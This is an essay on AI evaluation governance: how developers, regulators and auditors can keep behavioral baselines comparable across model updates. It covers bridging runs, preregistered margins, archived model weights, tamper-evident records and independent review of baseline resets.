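Safety frameworks deal with extreme risks, while OpenAI's standard for everyday behavior is the Model Spec, which the company calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026). On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values. The foundation is staying faithful to what people intend, and the others are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that more capable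 models need to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The company also changed some default behaviors and retired much of its detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

This is an acceptance in the sense used for baseline resets, because OpenAI changed what it wants from its models. It also changed the standard before it changed the models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, reports OpenAI as saying that current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

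An auditor who graded a model under the old Spec in September and under the new one in November could therefore find a difference even though the model was the same. The bridging run in this case consists of grading the same answers under both versions. Without it, nobody will be able to tell how much of any improvement in OpenAI's next model comes from better behavior and how much from the new definition of good behavior.

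Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new Specs line by line. He found them similar overall and considered most of the edits improvements. According to the changelog, OpenAI moved the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from the root level, which users cannot override, to a level they can override. If a user tells an AI agent not to report which files it deletes, an agent that obeys would have broken the old rule as written but may be following the new one, so a test of this behavior needs a new scoring rule as well as a new baseline. The practical difference may be small, since users could already achieve the same result, according to an AI model that Mowshowitz consulted.

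Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that what OpenAI described as style guidance included whole sections telling models to love humanity and be curious, which he does not consider matters of style. Whether or not he is right about their importance, the dispute shows why a summary of changes cannot replace the two full texts. A developer that labels a change of values as a change of style, even in good faith, makes the same mistake as one that records an acceptance as a recalibration.

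OpenAI has signed the EU code, which requires developers to specify in a Model Report how they intend the model to behave. This includes its principles, their order of priority, the subjects it should refuse and its system prompt. A regulator with successive reports could compare intended and measured behavior for each version, which the public usually can't do.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

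GovAI describes company policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with the most computing power. Large developers must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If they materially modify it, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. All developers covered by the law must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in this report.

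The law leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. This at least makes the rule public, so outsiders can hold the company to it. But a company could compare each modification only with the previous version, and small changes would then never require a report, however many accumulated. Comparing with the last reported version would prevent this.

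In a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic explains that it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. A change to the policy may therefore not change the framework that the law covers, and the duty to justify it within 30 days may not apply. Anyone following Anthropic's commitments has to watch both documents.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The version the legislature passed that June had a stronger rule on records. It would have required developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as a model was in use plus five years. An auditor could use such records to run an old test on a new model years later, which a published summary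 of the results does not allow.

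## An update procedure that preserves earlier baselines

None of these rules covers how to replace a baseline. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) comes closest. It is about AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools, but most of its method would suit any update that a developer tests before release. Lonkar has tried the method only in a simulation, and nobody seems to have tested a complete update procedure on a commercial model. Most of the steps below have some separate support from medicine, simulations or experiments on AI models, but combining them is an inference.

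1. Before anyone runs the probes on the new version, the developer records what the update should change, which behaviors it must not harm, the margins, and the earlier versions to compare it with.
2. The developer compares the new version with the previous version, the original reference and the best earlier version that passed.
3. If the probes, scorer or settings have changed, the developer does a bridging run.
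4. The results go into a dated record that people can add to but not rewrite, with old measures beside new ones.
5. Someone outside the team releasing the model decides whether to reset the baseline.
6. Auditors get what they need to check that decision, and a way to have errors corrected.

### Writing the plan before seeing results

Drug trials provide the best evidence for the first step, since the remdesivir and gabapentin cases differed mainly in whether anyone had seen results before changing the outcome measures. The FDA's change control plans show that a regulator and a company can agree on tests before the new software exists.

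Following Lonkar's method, the developer states in the plan at least one thing the update should improve, the smallest improvement worth having, and how much each protected behavior may worsen. For example, an update might have to cut refusals of harmless medical questions by at least three points without raising compliance with harmful requests by more than half a point.

Under Lonkar's rules, the developer also freezes the new version and tests it on examples that nobody used to build it. If the developer adjusts the model after seeing the results, the adjusted version needs fresh examples. This rule makes it harder to tune a model to known test examples, but results from new examples normally can't be compared with earlier ones. A developer can keep results comparable by drawing each sample from one large private pool and giving the same sample to every version in the comparison.

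A test can also be inconclusive, when the data show neither that a loss is within the margin nor that it is too large. Lonkar would keep the current version in that case, and allow more sampling only if the plan provided for it. Without that restriction, the developer could keep collecting data until the update passed by luck.

The obvious objection is the amount of testing required, which is very large for Lonkar's statistical guarantee. Suppose a developer runs five tests on each update, accepts a 5% risk of ever approving a bad one, and wants to confirm that an unchanged behavior is within half a point of the reference. If the developer divides the margin equally between the two sources of error, Lonkar's formulas require about 7.4 million fresh prompts for that behavior. They also require about 30 million more on which both the everyday scorer and a more trusted one grade the answers,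 and later updates need even more prompts.

The numbers are this large because the formulas assume almost nothing about the scores and must hold even in the worst case. The usual sample-size formula gives about 12,000 prompts per model when harmful compliance is near 2%, with a 5% risk of error in each test and 80% power. A developer can therefore follow Lonkar's rules using ordinary statistics, but loses the guarantee that covers an unlimited number of updates.

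### Comparing with three earlier versions

Suppose the original reference model complied with 2.0% of harmful requests, a later version with 1.2%, and the current version with 1.6%. A proposed update complies with 1.9%. With a half-percentage-point margin, it passes against the original and current versions but fails against the best earlier version, which is 0.7 points better. The rise-and-fall simulation by Feng and colleagues showed that a rule using only the first model can miss this kind of decline.

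A developer needs to compare an update only with the best earlier version if scores are exact and the margins are equal, because an update close to the best cannot be much worse than any other. When scores contain error, however, a version can look best partly by luck. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.2 points, the highest score will typically be about 0.3 points too high. The developer should therefore rerun the apparent best version alongside the update instead of relying on its stored score.

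Different versions may also be best at different things. One might have the highest refusal rate on harmful requests and another the lowest on harmless ones, and perhaps no model can match both. Falling short of the best version is therefore a good reason to review an update, but it should not automatically block it. The developer still needs the previous version to trace a change to a single update, and the original as a baseline that wasn't selected for its score.

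*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) makes a similar distinction for recommendation systems, separating three reference points: a "business baseline", the direct parent of an experiment, and the strongest comparable ancestor. The purpose there is to find improvements, so this is not evidence that the three comparisons prevent a gradual loss of safety.

Lonkar uses two comparators. The update has to improve on the current version, and its protected behaviors have to stay within a margin of a fixed reference. If the developer replaces that reference, the new one must first pass a test against the old one, which Lonkar calls a bridge test. The worst total loss then has a known limit:

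$$Q(A) - Q(A_0) \ge -\left(\epsilon + \sum_k \rho_k\right)$$

Here *Q* is the score on a protected behavior (higher is better), *A* is the latest version, and *A*₀ is the original reference. The margin for the latest version is *ε*, and *ρ*ₖ is the loss the developer allowed at the *k*th replacement of the reference. With half-point margins and four replacements, the total loss could reach 2.5 points.

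The limit is at least explicit, but it grows with every replacement. A developer who keeps the original reference can compare the latest version with it directly and set one limit on the total change. Lonkar's limit also holds only if the measure and the mix of requests stay the same, so it does not cover a change of probes or scorer.

### Two baselines for weapons costs

Since 2006, US law has required the Pentagon to compare the unit cost of a major weapon with both an original and a current baseline, for almost the same reason. Under the 1982 Nunn-McCurdy Act, the Pentagon must notify Congress when that cost rises too far above a baseline. Before 2006, the threshold was 15% above the current baseline. A Department of Defense glossary explains that Congress changed the law to stop programs from avoiding a report by adopting a new baseline shortly before they reached 15%.

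| Type of breach | Rise over current baseline | Rise over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

The U.S. Code published in August 2025 still contained these thresholds. Suppose a missile's cost rises from $1 million to $1.14 million, the Pentagon makes that the current baseline, and the cost then rises to $1.3 million. The second rise is only 14%, but the cost is now 30% above the original $1 million, so the Pentagon has to report it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016) reports that 11 programs that had not been in breach before went into significant breach because of the new rule.

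The Pentagon can revise the current baseline at set points in a program, but its policy forbids revisions made to avoid a breach. The original baseline is harder to replace because, under the U.S. Code, a revised estimate can count as the original only if costs have grown past the critical threshold. AI developers could adopt a similar rule against replacing an original reference before they have reported the total change from it.

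Congress allowed a reset when it introduced the original baseline. For programs already more than 50% over their original estimate, the current estimate became the "original" one. Air & Space Forces Association's *Resetting the Baseline* notes that the F-22A fighter and the Global Hawk drone therefore did not count as breaches. However, a note in the U.S. Code required every later cost report on such a program to show both the first original estimate, unadjusted, and its replacement, so readers could still see the full overrun.

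The law has changed reporting more than it has changed costs. Since 2009, a program with a critical breach is supposed to end unless the Secretary of Defense certifies that it should continue. Even so, the Congressional Research Service, which counted 24 critical breaches from 2007 to 2015, found that cancellations were rare. Few analysts credited the law with a recent slowdown in cost growth.

Managers also found ways around the law. The Marine Corps reportedly cut a planned purchase of attack helicopters from 105 to 58 to avoid a critical breach. The estimated costs of two aircraft carriers rose by 22.9% and 24.0% without a breach because the law applied to the whole carrier program. An AI developer could similarly hide a behavioral change by dropping probes or averaging a bad category with good ones, so the original baseline needs to list the probes and the score for each category.

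The law can also raise a false alarm. When the Pentagon nearly halved an order for small bombs, the price per bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the official cost per unit rose 17% because the fixed development costs were spread over fewer bombs. Congress later relaxed one consequence of a critical breach for programs whose costs would have risen very little without the change in quantity. To use this exception, the Pentagon must calculate what the cost would have been at the old quantity, much as a bridging run separates a change of method from a change in the model.

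### A worked bridging run

Suppose a developer replaces both a model and the AI scorer that checks its answers for harmful compliance. The plan allows a rise of no more than 0.5 points. The bridging run gives these results:

| | Old model | New model | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scorer | 2.0% | 3.1% | 1.1 points |
| New scorer | 1.4% | 2.4% | 1.0 point |

Without the bridging run, the developer would have only the stored 2.0% for the old model and the new scorer's 2.4% for the new one. The apparent rise is 0.4 points, so the update passes. But with either scorer applied to both models, the rise is at least twice the margin. The difference between the published figures splits into its two parts like this:

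$$2.4 - 2.0 = (2.4 - 1.4) + (1.4 - 2.0) = 1.0 - 0.6$$

The model became 1.0 point worse, and the new scorer's leniency hid 0.6 points of the drop. The new scorer may well be more accurate. That would justify using it from now on, but not comparing its score for the new model with the old scorer's score for the old model.

More data would make this mistake harder to notice. With 10,000 independent prompts per model, the 95% confidence interval for the mismatched comparison runs from about zero to 0.8 points, so the update would fail a strict non-inferiority test. With 200,000 prompts, the upper end falls just below 0.5 and the update passes, because extra prompts don't correct for the difference between the scorers. Scoring both models with the new scorer already gives a clear result at 10,000 prompts, with an interval of about 0.6 to 1.4 points.

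A difference of 0.6 points between scorers is modest. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes a test in which two versions of Claude Opus reviewed the same 24 papers and were told to accept about 30%. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. The gap in acceptance rates changed with the instructions but never fell below 43 percentage points, so a developer can't rely on a better prompt to make two scorers agree.

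A scorer needs checking even when its listed version hasn't changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a dated version of GPT-4o, used as an evaluator, produced a strong effect in eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in eight identical runs in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update. A fault in the software that reads the evaluator's replies could also produce the zeros. Either problem would make the May baseline useless for comparison with June.

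A bridging run does not correct every bias. As Kaplan argues, a scorer's constant errors cancel when it grades both models. A bias toward the new model's answers does not cancel, and could arise if the developer trained that model on the scorer's ratings. In Lonkar's simulation, a scorer overstated each update's improvement by 25 points. A developer who relied on it accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series of ten updates. When the developer checked a separate sample against a trusted scorer and corrected for the difference, the developer accepted no harmful updates.

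With the correction, the developer needed more data to accept good updates reliably. With 5,000 examples for testing and 5,000 for checking the scorer, it accepted only 53% to 76% of them, depending on the scorer's bias. With 20,000 of each, it accepted all of them. The simulated updates were unusually easy to judge. The good ones improved performance by 25 points, and the protected behavior had a 20-point margin, which would be far too wide for harmful compliance. For a real update, it would be sensible to have people grade a random sample of both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

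### Old tests and retired models

The cost of a bridging run depends on what has changed.

| Change | What the developer runs | Are saved answers enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Both scorers on both models' answers | Yes, if the old scorer still works |
| Probes | Both sets of probes on both models | No, the old model has to answer the new probes |
| Settings | Both models under both settings | No, unless the developer had already tested the old model both ways |
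| Alarm threshold | Both thresholds on the same results | Yes |

Replacing a scorer is therefore the easiest case if the developer has kept every answer. New probes are harder, and sometimes the old test is no longer worth keeping. For example, a test that counts every partial answer as a failure is misleading if the developer now wants safe partial answers. The developer should run it one last time on both models and record why the series ends. A test that has merely become easy is still useful, because a model that used to pass every item can get worse. The developer can run it alongside its replacement for several more versions with little extra work.

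Retired models are the most serious obstacle. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked four language models to decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025 and tried to repeat it a year later. By then, the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth had the same name and still favored founders from elite universities, but the effect was about four-fifths as large. The notice periods in the providers' documentation ranged from none to six months.

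A developer can prevent this loss by keeping the model's weights. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and called this a low-cost step. Keeping models available to the public is more expensive, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. But for a bridging run, the developer only has to load the old model long enough to run the probes.

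According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of claude.ai and, on request, through the API. It has not promised to do this for other models. Its promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company does. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if the company ceases to exist. An outside custodian would also make it harder for a developer to delete an inconvenient reference model.

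Restoring a model's weights alone does not restore its old behavior. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* warns that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". It describes a hosted model that reasoned before answering on 59% of runs in June but on 100% when the researchers later tried to recreate the June settings. The developer needs to archive the system prompt, safety filters and serving software as well as the weights. Before using a restored model as a reference, the developer should rerun some old probes on it and compare the answers with the saved ones.

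If the old model is gone and nobody can run the new probes on it, maintainers should start a new series and mark the break. They should also record that no one knows how much the model changed between the two series.

### A record that nobody can rewrite

Congressional Research Service analysts could describe the helicopter and carrier cases because earlier estimates were still available. Registry histories also let people trace changes to trials, as Holst and colleagues' audit showed. AI developers should likewise keep every version of a baseline and record each correction as a new entry that links to the mistake and explains it.

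Each entry needs separate fields for the exact model, service, probes, scorer, settings and threshold. It must also record the results by category, the reason for any change, who requested and approved the change, and when someone first ran the probes on the new version. Trial registries usually have no equivalent of that last date.

The developer can make tampering detectable with hashes, the file-based codes that Replicate uses to identify model versions. If each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, altering an old entry changes every later hash. The developer then publishes the latest hash or deposits it with an auditor. This is standard practice in computing, but no one has tested whether it improves AI baselines.

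Hashes also help when a developer has good reason not to publish its probes, such as when some contain dangerous biology or real users' conversations. The developer can publish the hash of the secret file before testing and give the file to an auditor later. The auditor recalculates the hash, and a match shows that the probes have not changed since the hash was published. The public can still see the number of probes in each category, the scores, the dates and the reasons.

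A hash can't reveal a test that the developer never recorded. Someone could run the probes privately, see the scores, and then file the plan that was supposed to precede testing. An outside auditor can prevent this by withholding the probes until the plan is recorded.

Published reports should also show the old measures beside the new ones. In the worked example, the system card would show all four percentages and keep reporting the old scorer's results for later versions until the new series was long enough to be useful. Two or three releases might be enough, though there is no evidence for any particular number.

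### Who decides on a reset

A team about to release a model has a strong interest in a favorable comparison. The journal editors in the COMPare project were in a similar position, and they rarely corrected articles they had approved. In a more encouraging case, the Pentagon reported cost growth in a program to destroy chemical weapons as a significant breach in 2010. A separate cost-assessment office then reviewed the program and found the breach was critical, and the next report included the correction.

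This case shows what a reviewer with access to the figures can do, though one case doesn't prove that independent review works. The reviewer could be a safety officer who reports to the board at a small AI company, or an outside auditor at a large one. Either way, two people should first judge the proposed reset separately, since the TARG group's reviewers often noticed different problems.

Developers will worry that a strict reviewer could block useful updates. Separating the decision to release a model from the decision to reset the baseline removes much of this risk. Suppose a new model is far better at diagnosing rare diseases but fails the half-point margin on harmful compliance. The company might still release it if the benefit is large and the absolute risk is acceptable. The record then shows the failed comparison, the size of the loss and the name of the person who accepted it. The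 old baseline stays in force, so the next version is still measured against its lower rate of harmful compliance.

The same arrangement works for emergencies. If a developer finds that a model is leaking private data, it should release the fix at once and finish the comparisons within a fixed number of days. No baseline should be reset until the comparisons are finished. The reviewer also needs a deadline, since delays to good updates were the main drawback of caution in Feng and colleagues' simulations.

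Lonkar suggests limiting the effects of a mistake with a "canary" stage, in which a new version first handles a small share of the work, with rules for when to stop the trial. If the new version fails, the developer restores the old one. But restoring an AI agent's settings won't bring back a file it deleted or unsend an email, so agents that can take such actions need tighter limits during the trial.

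### Which changes need a full comparison

Developers change their products constantly, so a full comparison after every change would be impractical. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns against reviewing every change or checking too few, and recommends that outsiders do more automated monitoring. Facchini proposes repeating an audit when the model changes instead of on a fixed date. New York City, for example, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, even though a provider can replace the model behind the tool several times in that period.

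Abraham and Bucknall propose the most specific rule, which would replace vague phrases such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores or refusals on a fixed safety test shift past a threshold, or a new dangerous ability appears | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift past a threshold | Updated documentation |
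| Component | The company changes a part such as the system prompt, a safety filter, the routing of requests or the available tools | A logged disclosure within a fixed time |

The component trigger may be the most useful because it applies even when tests detect no change. It would have covered the length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt, even though the change passed several weeks of internal testing. The other two triggers depend on thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations, so someone still has to decide which behaviors matter and how much change is too much.

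They also acknowledge that a company could tune its model to the test prompts while its behavior worsens elsewhere. Changing the prompts regularly or giving private ones to qualified outsiders would reduce this problem but not remove it. The triggers apply mainly to models that a company runs itself, since anyone can modify a model whose weights are public.

Another weakness is that Abraham and Bucknall don't specify which earlier version to measure changes from. Measuring from both the last full evaluation and the original reference would keep small updates from adding up without setting off a trigger. A yearly check is still useful as a backup because it can catch changes that nobody has noticed.

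### What a company that uses a model can do

A hospital or bank that buys access to a model can't control the provider's updates, but it can test them against its own needs. Chishti and colleagues propose a method for these customers, known as deployers. The deployer writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements for its product, and groups its tests by type of risk. A "compatibility gate" then blocks a new version pending review if any group of tests falls short of the requirements. For a programming assistant, the requirements might be that more than 95% of database programs pass their tests, every data file has the right format, and no program has a security flaw.

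These absolute requirements do not change with the reference model, so they protect against gradual decline below the limit. But they permit a large decline above it. An update that lowers the pass rate from 99.9% to 95.1% still passes, even though the failure rate has risen almost fiftyfold. Deployers should therefore also compare versions.

Chishti and colleagues tried the method by hand on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each three to five times. Login and database functions were fairly stable, while tasks that required a strict data format produced more failures. In one, Sonnet 4 wrote the program in JavaScript instead of Python. Testing each type of task separately makes such failures easier to find, but the trial was too small to show that a version is safe. A prompt that produces no failures in five runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

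Chishti and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the prompts and thresholds by judgment, that they don't know how many tests would cover the important risks, and that repeated testing takes time and money. A deployer can't tell whether a failure comes from new weights, a new filter or chance.

The gate works only when the deployer can refuse the update. If the provider changes the model behind an existing name, the deployer's customers may be using the new version before the first test runs. A fixed snapshot gives the deployer time to test, and the deployer can switch to a second model if one has already passed.

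### What auditors need

An outside auditor depends even more on the provider's cooperation. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that companies and evaluators almost always negotiate their contracts privately and case by case, and that companies often give outsiders access only after they have released a change. To check a baseline reset, an auditor needs terms that cover at least the following:

- **Old versions.** The auditor must be able to run the original reference, the previous version and the best accepted version, with the settings that customers use. If the company has retired them, it should restore them from preserved weights.
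- **Sealed probes.** Some of the probes should be ones that the developer has never seen.
- **The full history.** This includes failed comparisons, abandoned tests and the answers themselves, so that the auditor can regrade them.

Sending sealed probes through the company's API exposes them, because the company can save every request. The auditor could instead run the model on a computer that the company's training team can't access, or use each probe only a few times before retiring it. The company can publish retired probes with the models' answers so that outsiders can check the auditor's work.

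The company's terms of service shouldn't stop anyone from doing these tests. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for people who test models in good faith for auditing, governance or academic research. They suggest it could require open methods, notice to the provider and non-commercial intent. The last condition might exclude the professional auditors that companies and regulators hire, so a rule based on the purpose of the test would work better than one based on whether the tester is paid.

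Auditors also need a way to get errors corrected. When an auditor shows that a baseline is wrong, the developer should attach the correction to the original entry and recheck every later update that relied on that baseline. In the worked example, suppose the developer skipped the bridging run and stored 2.4% as the new baseline. The next model scores 2.8% with the same scorer and passes by 0.1 points. An auditor later regrades the first model's saved answers and finds that its score should have been 1.4%. Correcting only the first comparison would leave the second marked as a pass, even though the newest model is 1.4 points worse than the first.
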